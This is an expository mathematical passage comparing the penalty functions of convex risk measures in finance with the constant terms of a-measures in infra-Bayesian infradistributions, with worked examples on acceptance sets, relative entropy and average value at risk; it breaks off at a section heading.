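# Penalty functions of convex risk measures and the constant term of infradistributions

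## What are the two objects, and what does comparing them require?

A convex risk measure is a rule from mathematical finance that turns an uncertain payoff into a number, the amount of capital that would make the payoff safe enough to hold. An infradistribution is a generalised probability distribution from infra-Bayesian theory, a branch of learning and decision theory. It also turns an uncertain payoff into a number, the payoff's expected value in the worst case. Both can also be described as a worst case over measures. The risk measure uses probability measures, each with a penalty attached, while the infradistribution uses measures that each have a constant attached. These descriptions look very similar, but whether the constant is the penalty under another name depends on signs, on the total mass of the measures, and on several continuity conditions that enter the two theories at different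 points.

### Risk as a capital requirement

Let X be a set of outcomes and let a payoff f be a bounded function on X, with larger values better. In finance f(x) is the discounted net worth of a position at the end of a trading period if outcome x occurs. Some positions are acceptable, for example to a supervising agency, and others are not. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, define the risk of f as the least amount of money that makes it acceptable:

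ρ(f) = inf { c : f + c is acceptable }.

A negative value means that the holder could take money out and still have an acceptable position.

The standard example is Value at Risk, which counts a position as acceptable if the probability of a loss is below a fixed level. Föllmer and Knispel note that this rule does not depend on the size of the loss and may penalise diversification. For example, suppose the level is 1 per cent and a bond gains 2 with probability 0.992 and loses 100 with probability 0.008. The bond is acceptable, and it would still be acceptable if the loss were 10,000. If half the money is instead put into each of two such bonds that default independently, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.992², about 1.6 per cent, and even a single default produces a net loss of 49. The diversified position is therefore unacceptable, although each bond alone is acceptable.

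The axioms for a convex risk measure rule this out. Monotonicity requires that ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g) whenever f ≥ g in every outcome, since a position that never pays less cannot need more capital. Cash additivity requires that ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c for every constant c, because money already in the position reduces the money still to be added, one for one. Convexity requires that

ρ(pf + (1 − p)g) ≤ pρ(f) + (1 − p)ρ(g) for 0 ≤ p ≤ 1,

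because diversification should not raise the requirement.

Setting c = ρ(f) in cash additivity gives ρ(f + ρ(f)) = 0, so the position together with its required capital is exactly acceptable. Cash additivity also means that full convexity follows from a weaker condition, that a mixture is no riskier than the riskier of its two parts. The positions f + ρ(f) and g + ρ(g) both have risk 0, so under the weaker condition their mixture has risk at most 0. That mixture is pf + (1 − p)g plus the sure amount pρ(f) + (1 − p)ρ(g), and moving the sure amount outside ρ gives the full convexity inequality.

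A coherent risk measure satisfies one further axiom, positive homogeneity, which requires ρ(af) = aρ(f) for a ≥ 0, so that doubling a position doubles the capital. This axiom is often too strong. Föllmer and Knispel show that if the holder may hedge with traded assets, but only within convex trading constraints, the resulting capital requirement is convex but in general not coherent, even when the initial risk measure is. For example, someone who may buy at most a thousand units of a hedge can cover a small position fully but a position ten times the size only in part.

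### Worst cases with a constant attached

Infra-Bayesian theory is designed for agents whose hypotheses do not contain the true environment, as is usual when the world is more complex than any model the agent can compute. Such an agent can still learn some properties of its environment, for instance that every other bit of a sequence is 0. It values each option by the worst case among all environments consistent with those properties.

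A hypothesis in this setting could be a set of probability distributions. Diffractor and Vanessa found that insufficient, and they use an example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to explain why. Someone sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is always 0.5 if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The speaker does not know which environment is real and has no probabilities for the two. When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is sensible because it increases the reward in the first environment and makes no difference in the second.

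Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the speaker ignores the tails branch, each word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both words have a worst case of 0. But the tails branch contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the plan's value in the first environment and ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. With these amounts included, "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first environment and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25. "Tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the first and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. The speaker should therefore say "tails", which is also what they would have planned before the toss.

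For each environment, this example requires a measure on the outcomes still possible, which here has total mass ½, and a constant for the value secured elsewhere. An a-measure is such a pair (m, b), with m a non-negative measure and b ≥ 0. It values a payoff f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f against m. An infradistribution takes the lowest such value over a set H of a-measures, subject to a normalisation and some continuity conditions. If the pairs that determine these lowest values all have mass 1 and constant 0, the infradistribution gives the lowest expected value of f over a set of probability measures and is called "crisp". Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction, develops most of the theory in the crisp case and goes beyond it only in the last of its five parts.

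### One sign for both

Risk is bad and expected value is good, so the two theories start with opposite signs. The remedy is to work throughout with

h(f) = −ρ(f),

the utility form of the risk measure. Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007), in *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, make the same change and call the result a concave monetary utility functional. In this form h is increasing and concave, and cash additivity reads h(f + c) = h(f) + c. The infra-Bayesian texts have the same equation under the name C-additivity.

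With its original sign, the penalty representation is ρ(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−f] − α(Q) }, the worst expected loss after subtracting a penalty. Multiplying by −1 turns the supremum into an infimum and the minus before α into a plus. With that change, the two representations are as follows.

| | Convex risk measure | Infradistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a payoff | h(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) } | h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of { m(f) + b } |
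| Measure | a probability measure Q, mass 1 | a non-negative measure m, of any mass λ |
| Added number | α(Q), possibly infinite | b ≥ 0 |
| Value of sure amounts | h(c) = h(0) + c for every c | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |
| Usual payoffs | bounded measurable functions | bounded continuous functions |

The first version of infra-Bayesian theory admitted only payoffs with values between 0 and 1, but it also allowed signed measures as long as the constant was large enough to keep every value non-negative.

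In a small example, there are two outcomes, good and bad, and two probability measures with a finite penalty. The first gives the bad outcome probability ½ and has penalty 0, and the second gives it probability 0.9 and has penalty 2. A payoff f of 10 in the good outcome and 0 in the bad one is worth 5 + 0 = 5 under the first measure and 1 + 2 = 3 under the second, so h(f), the smaller value, is 3. A tenth of that payoff is worth 0.5 under the first and 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 under the second, so h(f/10) = 0.5, whereas positive homogeneity would give 0.3. The second, more pessimistic measure determines h only when the stakes are large enough to outweigh its penalty.

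### Concave functions as lower envelopes

Both representations rest on one fact of convex analysis: a concave function is, under a mild condition, the lower envelope of the affine functions that lie above it. An affine function is a linear one plus a constant. The parabola −x² shows everything that matters. For any number s,

−2sx + s² = −x² + (x − s)²,

so the line with slope −2s and constant s² touches the parabola at x = s and lies above it everywhere else. Therefore

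−x² = inf over s of { −2sx + s² }.

At x = 3, for instance, s = 2 and s = 4 both give −8, and s = 3 gives the correct −9. The number s² is the constant term of the line, and steeper lines have larger constants. Without the constants, the infimum would be −∞ at every x other than 0. Dropping the constants and keeping only the slopes with s between −1 and 1 gives the envelope −2|x|, which is concave and scales with x. This is the one-dimensional picture of a coherent risk measure.

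The constants can also be recovered from the function. For a concave function g and a slope k, the smallest c for which kx + c lies on or above g everywhere is

c(k) = sup over x of { g(x) − kx }.

For g(x) = −x² and k = −2s, the supremum occurs at x = s and equals s², as expected. Textbooks usually state this for convex functions, defining the convex conjugate of F as F*(k) = sup over x of { kx − F(x) }. With F = −g, the constant c(k) is F*(−k), so the two conventions differ only in their minus signs.

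Now let payoffs f take the place of the numbers x, and let the expectation E_Q[f] take the place of the product kx. The smallest constant for the "slope" Q becomes

α_min(Q) = sup over f of { h(f) − E_Q[f] },

the minimal penalty of Q. *Convex Hedging in Incomplete Markets* (2016) gives the same quantity as the conjugate of ρ, evaluated at minus the density of Q, and describes the penalty as a statement of how seriously one takes the model Q. A high penalty means that the model counts only for payoffs on which it predicts something very bad.

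Much of the later difficulty comes from the mild condition. For example, the function g on the non-negative numbers with g(0) = −1 and g(x) = 0 for x > 0 is concave. But any line that lies above g for all x > 0 has a constant of at least 0, so the envelope is 0 at x = 0 and does not reproduce the downward jump of g to −1. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, such jumps are the only obstacle for finite-valued concave functions, so the envelope equals g if g is upper semicontinuous, meaning that g(x) is never below the upper limit of the values of g at points approaching x. An infinite-dimensional space of payoffs has several notions of "approaching", and the choice among them determines which slopes the envelope needs.

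### Which measures can serve as slopes

If X is finite, a slope m is a list of weights, one for each outcome, and m(f) is the weighted sum of the values of f. If X is infinite, the possible slopes depend on which payoffs are allowed. They are the continuous linear functionals on the space of payoffs, which make up its dual space, and some of them are not measures in the ordinary sense.

An ordinary measure is countably additive, which means that the measure of a union of disjoint sets A₁, A₂, … is the sum of their measures, even when the sequence is infinite. A finitely additive measure has to obey this rule only for finitely many sets at a time. On the natural numbers, there are finitely additive probability measures that give every finite set the value 0 and the whole space the value 1. Their existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down. Let fₙ be the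 payoff that is 1 on all numbers above n and 0 elsewhere. As n grows, fₙ falls to 0 at every outcome, yet such a measure gives every fₙ the expectation 1.

When payoffs are continuous and the space X is compact, the dual consists only of countably additive measures, positive or signed. This is the Riesz representation theorem. Suppose continuous payoffs fₙ decrease to 0 at every point of X. For any ε > 0, the sets where fₙ ≥ ε are closed, each contains the next, and no point belongs to all of them, so by compactness one of them is empty. The maximum of fₙ therefore tends to 0. An increasing linear functional L satisfies L(fₙ) ≤ L(1) · max fₙ, so L(fₙ) also tends to 0. This continuity along decreasing sequences allows L to be written as an integral against a countably additive measure. A general continuous linear functional is the difference of two increasing ones, so it is an integral against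 a signed countably additive measure.

Both hypotheses are necessary. The argument fails on the natural numbers, which are not compact, because the maximum of each payoff fₙ above is 1. It also fails on the compact interval [0, 1] if discontinuous payoffs are allowed. For example, the function that is 1 strictly between 0 and 1/n and 0 elsewhere decreases to 0 at every point as n grows, but its maximum is always 1.

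The two theories start with different classes of payoffs. Work on risk measures usually allows all bounded measurable payoffs, and for these Föllmer and Knispel obtain a representation by finitely additive probability measures. *Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) still uses finitely additive measures. Restricting the representation to countably additive measures requires some continuity of h, as Föllmer and colleagues point out. Infra-Bayesian theory began with continuous payoffs on a compact metric space, where the dual contains only countably additive measures, so the problem arose only with the later extension to non-compact spaces.

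Two more notions are needed for non-compact spaces. Probability measures μₙ converge weakly to μ if the expectation of every bounded continuous payoff under μₙ tends to its expectation under μ. Point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge weakly to the point mass at 1, even though they are all at different points. Point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on do not converge weakly to any probability measure on the natural numbers, nor does any subsequence, because the mass moves off to infinity.

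Tightness rules out such escape. A set of measures is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set contains all but at most ε of the mass of every measure in the set. On a Polish space (a separable space whose topology comes from a complete metric, such as the real line), Prokhorov's theorem says that a set of probability measures is tight exactly when every sequence in it has a weakly convergent subsequence. On a compact space every set of measures is tight, because the whole space is compact and contains all the mass. "Weak" also has another meaning in finance. When Föllmer and colleagues speak of weakly compact sets of densities with respect to a reference probability P, they test convergence against all bounded measurable payoffs, which is a stronger requirement.

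### Two histories and four questions

Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced coherent risk measures in 1999. Several people independently extended them to the convex case. Heath had a version in 2000, and the two papers that later work cites most appeared in 2002. One is by Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin. The other, Föllmer and Schied's *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, also proves the corresponding representation theorem. Föllmer and Knispel trace the coherent case to the earlier "upper expectations" of Huber's robust statistics, and find convex risk measures, up to a change of sign, already in Deprez and Gerber's actuarial premium principles. In economics, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini derived the formula inf { E_Q[u(f)] + α(Q) }, with u a utility function, from axioms about preference.

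Infra-Bayesian theory dates from August 2020, when its opening post appeared, according to the bibliography of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The post credits almost all of the ideas and theorems to Vanessa Kosoy. Her co-author, who writes as Diffractor, fleshed out the proofs. A later note on the post calls its notation obsolete and sends newcomers to Gelb's introduction. Diffractor and Kosoy place their work in the tradition of imprecise probability, and their opening post does not mention risk measures, so a comparison of the two duality theorems has to be derived from the definitions on each side.

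The sign is the most obvious thing to settle, and setting h = −ρ gives both α(Q) and b a plus sign. But an a-measure may have a mass other than 1, and it is not clear in advance what its constant then corresponds to. The Lipschitz condition bounds how fast h can change relative to the largest change in the payoff. It follows from the axioms for risk measures but is assumed for infradistributions, so the two bounds may differ. The theorems on risk measures use a continuity condition called the Fatou property, which means that if bounded payoffs converge outside a set of probability zero, the risk of the limit is at most the lower limit of the risks. The comparison must establish whether infra-Bayesian theory has an equivalent or does without one. On a non-compact outcome space, the financial literature requires a form of tightness, while infra-Bayesian theory requires compact almost-support,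 which means that payoffs agreeing on a suitable compact set must have nearly the same value. These two conditions are similar, but showing whether they coincide takes a proof or a counterexample.

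## How does a convex risk measure become a penalty on probability measures?

Suppose that X has finitely many outcomes and that every real-valued function on X counts as a payoff. Föllmer and Schied prove that ρ is then a convex risk measure exactly when some function α, which assigns each probability measure Q a real number or +∞, satisfies

ρ(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−f] − α(Q) } for every payoff f.

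In utility form, this is

h(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) }.

Föllmer and Knispel call this a robust representation. On a finite set it needs no continuity condition, because the axioms imply the continuity that the proof uses. Setting f = 0 gives h(0) = inf over Q of α(Q), so no penalty is smaller than h(0). If an empty position needs no capital and allows no withdrawal, then h(0) = 0 and all penalties are non-negative.

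One direction of the theorem is quick to prove. For a fixed Q with a finite penalty, the function that takes f to E_Q[f] + α(Q) is increasing, affine and cash additive. The infimum of a family of such functions is increasing, cash additive and concave, and it is finite if α is bounded below and finite for at least one Q. For the other direction, Föllmer and Schied construct the penalties from h alone by looking at which positions are acceptable.

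### The acceptance set

The acceptance set of h is

A = { f : h(f) ≥ 0 }.

By cash additivity, f − c belongs to A exactly when h(f) ≥ c. Therefore

h(f) = sup { c : f − c belongs to A },

which is the largest amount that the holder can withdraw while leaving an acceptable position. The set A thus contains the same information as h. It is convex because h is concave, and it contains every payoff that lies above one of its members because h is increasing.

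Conversely, Föllmer and Schied show that any non-empty convex set A of payoffs with this upward property defines a convex risk measure, as long as the holder of an empty position cannot withdraw unlimited cash. The acceptance set of the resulting measure may differ from A, but only at the boundary. For example, if A consists of the payoffs that are strictly positive in every outcome, the formula gives h(f) = min f, and the acceptance set of that h also contains payoffs that are 0 in some outcomes. To exclude such cases, they require that the points of A on any line segment starting in A form a closed set.

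The example with a good and a bad outcome from the previous section shows what A looks like. One measure there gives the bad outcome probability 0.5 and has penalty 0, and the other gives it probability 0.9 and has penalty 2. A payoff of u in the good outcome and v in the bad one is acceptable if

0.5u + 0.5v ≥ 0 and 0.1u + 0.9v ≥ −2.

Each inequality describes a half-plane, and the two boundary lines cross at (2.5, −2.5). A loss of up to 2.5 in the bad outcome is acceptable if the good outcome brings an equal gain. Beyond 2.5, each further unit of loss requires nine further units of gain. The payoff (10, 0) has value 3 because withdrawing 3 leaves (7, −3), which lies on the second line. The probabilities in Q determine the slope of a boundary line, and the penalty determines its distance from the origin.

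### From a boundary line to a probability measure

The penalty that the proof constructs is the largest expected loss under Q among acceptable positions:

α_min(Q) = sup over f in A of E_Q[−f].

The minimal penalty, the supremum of E_Q[−f] over acceptable payoffs f in A, equals the supremum of h(f) − E_Q[f] over all payoffs, the form given earlier. If f is acceptable, then h(f) ≥ 0, so E_Q[−f] is at most h(f) − E_Q[f], and the supremum over A cannot exceed the supremum over all payoffs. Conversely, for any payoff f, the position f − h(f) has value 0, so it is acceptable, and its expected loss under Q is h(f) − E_Q[f]. The supremum over all payoffs therefore cannot exceed the supremum over A.

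This step does not require X to be finite. *Risk Measures on Lipschitz Spaces* (2026) extends it to Lipschitz functions that vanish at a fixed base point. Non-zero constants are not admissible payoffs there, so a multiple of a fixed reference payoff replaces the sure amount, and the same identity follows.

It remains to prove the representation with α_min as the penalty. One inequality is immediate, since α_min(Q) ≥ h(f) − E_Q[f] rearranges to h(f) ≤ E_Q[f] + α_min(Q) for every Q. For the reverse inequality, fix a payoff g and any number c with

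c < inf over Q of { E_Q[g] + α_min(Q) }.

The aim is to show that h(g) ≥ c, or equivalently that g − c is acceptable. Suppose it is not. A finite-valued concave function on a finite-dimensional space is continuous, so A is a closed convex set, and g − c is a point outside it. The separating hyperplane theorem then provides a list of weights, one for each outcome, such that the weighted sum ℓ satisfies

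ℓ(g − c) < inf over f in A of ℓ(f).

Monotonicity shows that no weight is negative. Let f ≥ 0 be any payoff and let t ≥ 0. Since h(tf) ≥ h(0), the position tf − h(0) is acceptable, so tℓ(f) − h(0)ℓ(1) must exceed ℓ(g − c) for every t. If ℓ(f) were negative, the left side would fall below ℓ(g − c) for large t. The weights are not all zero, because the inequality between ℓ(g − c) and the infimum is strict. Their sum ℓ(1) is therefore positive, and dividing the weights by it gives a probability measure Q.

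For this Q, the separation inequality becomes

E_Q[g] − c < inf over f in A of E_Q[f] = −α_min(Q),

which gives E_Q[g] + α_min(Q) < c. But c was chosen below this sum for every Q, so g − c must be acceptable after all. Letting c rise to the infimum completes the proof.

In the two-outcome example, withdrawing 4 from (10, 0) leaves (6, −4), which is unacceptable. The probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 separate this position from A because its expected loss under them is 3, while no position in A has an expected loss above 2.

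The finiteness of X was needed only to show that A is closed. For bounded payoffs on a general probability space, Föllmer and Schied instead assume that A is closed in a topology whose continuous linear functionals are integrals against densities, and then repeat the argument. This assumption is equivalent to the Fatou property.

### Why this penalty is the smallest

Several penalty functions can represent the same risk measure, and α_min is the smallest of them. If α represents h, then h(f) ≤ E_Q[f] + α(Q) for every f and Q, so α(Q) ≥ h(f) − E_Q[f]. The supremum of the right side over f is α_min(Q), so α(Q) ≥ α_min(Q) for every Q.

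The penalty in the two-outcome example is not minimal. It is finite for only two measures, those that give the bad outcome probability q = 0.5 or q = 0.9. For any q between these values, the largest expected loss over A occurs at the corner (2.5, −2.5), where it equals

2.5q − 2.5(1 − q) = 5q − 2.5.

The minimal penalty is still 0 at q = 0.5 and 2 at q = 0.9, but it is 1 at q = 0.7, where the original penalty was infinite. Outside the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, both penalties are infinite. The minimal penalty is infinite there because acceptable positions far out along one of the boundary lines have arbitrarily large expected losses. Giving the intermediate measures finite penalties does not change h, since each adds a line that passes through the corner and does not cut into A.

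The filled-in penalty is convex, as α_min always is. For each fixed f, h(f) − E_Q[f] is an affine, continuous function of Q, and α_min is the supremum of these functions over f. A supremum of affine functions is convex, and a supremum of continuous functions is lower semicontinuous, meaning its value at Q is at most the lower limit of its values at measures approaching Q. When X is finite, the probability measures form a compact set, so some Q always attains the infimum in the representation with penalty α_min.

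*Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* also gives the version for infinite probability spaces. Föllmer and Schied show there that the minimal penalty is lower semicontinuous when densities converge against every bounded payoff. It is therefore also lower semicontinuous in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event.

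We can also start with a penalty and ask whether it is minimal for the risk measure it defines. *Characterization of the minimal penalty of a convex risk measure* (2012) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for penalties that are finite only on measures with a density relative to a reference probability. If X is finite, a penalty is minimal whenever it is convex, lower semicontinuous and finite somewhere. This follows from applying the Fenchel–Moreau theorem to the penalty, extended by +∞ to all lists of weights that are not probability measures. The conjugate operation takes the penalty to h, and applying it again recovers the penalty. Convex risk measures on a finite set therefore correspond one to one with penalties of this kind.

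Non-minimal penalties are still useful. Föllmer and Schied show that if a regulator has several risk measures and demands the largest of their capital requirements, the lowest of their penalties at each Q represents the combined measure. This pointwise minimum need not be convex in Q. The two-outcome example combines two risk measures in this way. The first has a finite penalty only at the first probability measure and the second only at the second, so the pointwise minimum is finite only at those two.

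For a coherent risk measure, the minimal penalty of each probability measure Q is either 0 or infinite. If some acceptable position has a positive expected loss under Q, multiplying it by ever larger numbers keeps it acceptable and makes the expected loss grow without bound, so the penalty is infinite. If no acceptable position has a positive expected loss under Q, the penalty is 0, because the zero payoff is acceptable. The measures with penalty 0 form what Föllmer and colleagues call the maximal representing set, the largest set whose worst-case expectation is h.

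### A penalty measured in trading profits

The acceptance form of the minimal penalty can be easier to calculate than the conjugate. Suppose that an asset costs 10 today and will be worth S at the end of the period, where S may turn out to be less than 10. A trader may hold between 0 and 1,000 units, and a position f is acceptable if some permitted holding ξ makes f + ξ(S − 10) non-negative in every outcome. The largest loss that a given holding can cover is ξ(S − 10), so the minimal penalty is

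α_min(Q) = sup over permitted ξ of ξ(E_Q[S] − 10) = 1,000 · max { E_Q[S] − 10, 0 }.

The penalty is the largest expected profit under Q that the trader can make from the asset. If S has mean 10.5 under Q, the penalty is 500. The higher the expected trading profit under Q, the less weight Q has in the capital requirement, because the permitted trades can cover larger losses under Q.

Without the limit of 1,000 units, the penalty is infinite when E_Q[S] exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, so the risk measure becomes coherent. Föllmer and Schied derive the corresponding formula for many trading dates. The penalty is the expected sum, under Q, of the best expected gain that the constraints permit at each date, conditional on the information available then. They also consider a trader who needs only to reach a position that is acceptable under another risk measure, instead of one that never loses money.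 If both risk measures have representations by probability measures with densities, the combined penalty is the sum of the two penalties.

### The route through conjugates

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, also introduced axioms for convex risk measures and derived a representation theorem from duality theory. Their later *On the penalty function and on continuity properties of risk measures* (2010) sets out the argument, which starts with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem and then uses monotonicity and cash additivity to remove slopes that are not probability measures.

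Both removals take one line. In utility form, a slope m has the constant

sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) },

and m contributes to h only if this constant is finite. Suppose that m(f) < 0 for some payoff f ≥ 0. Then h(tf) − m(tf) is at least h(0) + t|m(f)|, which grows without bound as t increases, so the constant is infinite. A slope with a finite constant must therefore be positive. For sure amounts c, cash additivity gives

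h(c) − m(c) = h(0) + c(1 − m(1)).

If m(1) is less than 1, this grows without bound as c goes to +∞, and if m(1) is greater than 1, as c goes to −∞. So the constant can be finite only if m(1) = 1. This second argument requires cash additivity. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin's representation for general increasing convex functions therefore includes positive slopes of any mass.

Föllmer and Schied's proof uses cash additivity at a different point. The hyperplane fixes the weights only up to a positive factor, and the proof chooses the factor that makes them sum to 1. This choice is harmless because cash additivity has already reduced the condition h(g) ≥ c to the condition that a single payoff, g − c, belongs to A. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem also rests on a separation argument, but it separates a point from the region under the graph of h, in a space with one extra dimension for the values of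 h. For a cash-additive h, that region consists of the pairs (f, c) with f − c in A, so the two separations contain the same information.

The conjugate route is more general because it applies to any space of payoffs paired with a suitable space of slopes. Frittelli (2010), in *Lectures for the Course on Foundations of Mathematical Finance*, lists the main cases. For bounded payoffs with the supremum norm, every convex risk measure is continuous, but the slopes include finitely additive measures. For the same payoffs with the coarser topology that Föllmer and Schied use, the slopes are only integrable densities, and lower semicontinuity becomes an extra assumption. For payoffs whose p-th power is integrable, with 1 ≤ p < ∞, the slopes are also densities.

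The settings differ substantively in which payoffs they allow. Föllmer and Schied's 2002 theorem covers bounded payoffs, while Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2004), in *Dynamic convex risk measures*, have a representation theorem for payoffs in L^p for every p from 1 to ∞. For instance, a normally distributed profit is unbounded but has an integrable square, so only the second theorem covers it. The 2010 paper extends the framework to Orlicz spaces, which replace the p-th power with a more general convex function that can be chosen to suit an investor's utility function.

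The same paper has a third way to write the penalty, which also makes it easier to interpret. For a cash-additive h,

α_min(Q) = sup { h(f) : E_Q[f] = 0 }.

Since h(f) − E_Q[f] = h(f − E_Q[f]), and the payoff f − E_Q[f] has expectation 0 under Q, α_min(Q) is the highest value of any position that costs nothing when prices are expectations under Q. In the two-outcome example with q = 0.7, the payoffs with expectation 0 have the form (7s, −3s). Their value is the smaller of 2s and 2 − 2s for s ≥ 0, and negative for s < 0. The highest value is 1, at s = 0.5, which agrees with the formula 5q − 2.5.

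### The entropic penalty

The best-known convex risk measure that is not coherent comes from exponential utility. Fix a reference probability P and let

h(f) = −log E_P[e^(−f)].

A position is acceptable when E_P[e^(−f)] ≤ 1, so large losses count exponentially. Föllmer and Schied identify the minimal penalty as the relative entropy of Q with respect to P,

H(Q|P) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP)],

where dQ/dP is the density of Q relative to P. On a finite set the density is the ratio of the two probabilities of each outcome. Relative entropy is 0 when Q = P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite by convention if Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability 0 under P.

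To derive this on a finite set, define a new probability measure P_f by reweighting P towards outcomes with low payoffs:

dP_f/dP = e^(−f) / E_P[e^(−f)].

The logarithm of this density is −f + h(f). Hence, for any Q with a density relative to P,

H(Q|P_f) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP) − log(dP_f/dP)] = H(Q|P) + E_Q[f] − h(f).

Rearranging gives

E_Q[f] + H(Q|P) = h(f) + H(Q|P_f).

The last term is never negative and is 0 only for Q = P_f. The minimum of the left side is therefore h(f), and only P_f attains it. This proves that relative entropy is a penalty for h.

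Relative entropy is also the minimal penalty. Suppose first that Q gives every outcome positive probability, and consider the payoff f = −log(dQ/dP). Then E_P[e^(−f)] = E_P[dQ/dP] = 1, so f is acceptable, and its expected loss under Q is H(Q|P). The largest expected loss under Q over A is therefore at least H(Q|P), and it cannot be more because α_min lies below every representing penalty. If Q gives some outcomes probability 0, replacing the density there by a small ε > 0 and letting ε tend to 0 gives the same result. Finally, if Q gives positive probability to an outcome x that P gives probability 0, a position that loses t at x and nothing elsewhere is acceptable for every t. Its expected loss under Q is tQ(x), which grows without bound as t increases, so the minimal penalty is infinite, as is H(Q|P).

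For a calculation with two equally likely outcomes, let P = (½, ½) and f = (0, 1). Then

h(f) = −log((1 + e^(−1))/2) ≈ 0.380.

The minimising measure has weights proportional to 1 and e^(−1), so Q ≈ (0.731, 0.269). The expectation under Q is 0.269 and the penalty is 0.111, which add up to 0.380. Other measures give a larger sum, because putting more weight on the second outcome raises the expectation and putting less weight on it raises the penalty.

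| Probability of the first outcome under Q | Expectation of f | Relative entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.420 |
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The last row also gives an upper bound on the position's value. However large the payoff in the second outcome, the sum for the measure that gives the first outcome probability 1 is still log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the value can never exceed log 2. Raising the payoff from 1 to 10 brings the value within 0.0001 of this bound, whereas under a coherent risk measure it would multiply the value by ten.

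A parameter θ > 0 controls the aversion to risk. For h(f) = −(1/θ) log E_P[e^(−θf)], the penalty is H(Q|P)/θ, as Föllmer and colleagues note, so a larger θ means a smaller penalty for departing from P. In the two-outcome example, as θ increases from near 0, h(f) falls from near the ordinary expectation, 0.5, toward the worst outcome, 0. It is about 0.487 for θ = 0.1 and about 0.137 for θ = 5.

For each θ, this h(f) is also the certainty equivalent of f, the sure amount with the same expected exponential utility. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin point out that this is special to exponential utility. For a general utility function, the certainty equivalent is not cash additive, and to find its penalty one must also optimise over the level of wealth.

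### The penalty of average value at risk

Average value at risk replaces the gradual charge of relative entropy by a sharp limit. At level κ, with 0 < κ ≤ 1, its penalty is

α(Q) = 0 if dQ/dP ≤ 1/κ everywhere, and α(Q) = ∞ otherwise.

No event may become more than 1/κ times as likely under Q as it is under P, but within that limit every measure counts fully. The utility form is therefore

h(f) = inf { E_Q[f] : dQ/dP ≤ 1/κ }.

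The minimising Q puts as much probability on the lowest payoffs as the limit allows, so h(f) is the average payoff over the worst fraction κ of the probability.

This penalty is minimal. If dQ/dP ≤ 1/κ, then h(f) − E_Q[f] is never positive, and it is 0 for f = 0, so the minimal penalty of Q is 0. If the density exceeds 1/κ on an event B of positive probability, then Q(B) > P(B)/κ. A position f that loses t if B occurs and nothing otherwise has value at least −tP(B)/κ and expectation −tQ(B) under Q. So h(f) − E_Q[f] is at least t(Q(B) − P(B)/κ), which grows without bound as t increases, and the minimal penalty of Q is infinite. By the same argument, the penalty is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event B with P(B) = 0.

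The bonds used earlier to criticise Value at Risk, which gain 2 or lose 100 in a default, show how the limit works. At κ = 0.01, the probability of default may rise by a factor of 100, from 0.008 to 0.8. The value is then

0.8 · (−100) + 0.2 · 2 = −79.6,

so the bond requires capital of 79.6. If the loss on default were 10,000, the requirement would be 7,999.6. For a portfolio split equally between two such bonds with independent defaults, the worst 1 per cent consists almost entirely of single defaults, with a net loss of 49, and includes a tiny probability of a double default. The requirement falls to about 49.3, so diversification now lowers it.

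Despite their different behaviour, the two penalties belong to one family. Föllmer and colleagues consider penalties of the form

α(Q) = E_P[g(dQ/dP)],

where g is a convex, lower semicontinuous function that is finite at 1 and grows faster than linearly. The choice g(x) = x log x gives relative entropy. If g is 0 up to 1/κ and infinite beyond, the result is average value at risk. For the whole family, the infimum over probability measures reduces to a maximisation over a single number z:

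h(f) = sup over z of { z + E_P[U(f − z)] }, where U(x) = inf over y > 0 of { xy + g(y) }.

For average value at risk, U(x) is 0 for gains and x/κ for losses, so the formula becomes

h(f) = sup over z of { z − E_P[max(z − f, 0)]/κ }.

For the single bond, z = 2 is optimal. The shortfall below 2 is 102 in a default, so its expectation is 102 · 0.008 = 0.816, and dividing by 0.01 gives 81.6. Subtracting this from 2 gives −79.6 again.

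## How does a concave expectation functional become a set of a-measures?

For a convex risk measure, cash additivity reduces the functional to one set of acceptable payoffs, and the hyperplanes touching that set give the penalties. An infradistribution need not be cash additive, so this reduction is not available in general. Diffractor and Kosoy instead take H to be the set of all pairs (m, b) for which the affine function f ↦ m(f) + b lies on or above h.

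The theory has two versions, which differ mainly in the payoffs on which h is defined. When h is defined on a wider range of payoffs, fewer affine functions lie above it on the whole range, so H contains fewer pairs.

### Payoffs between 0 and 1

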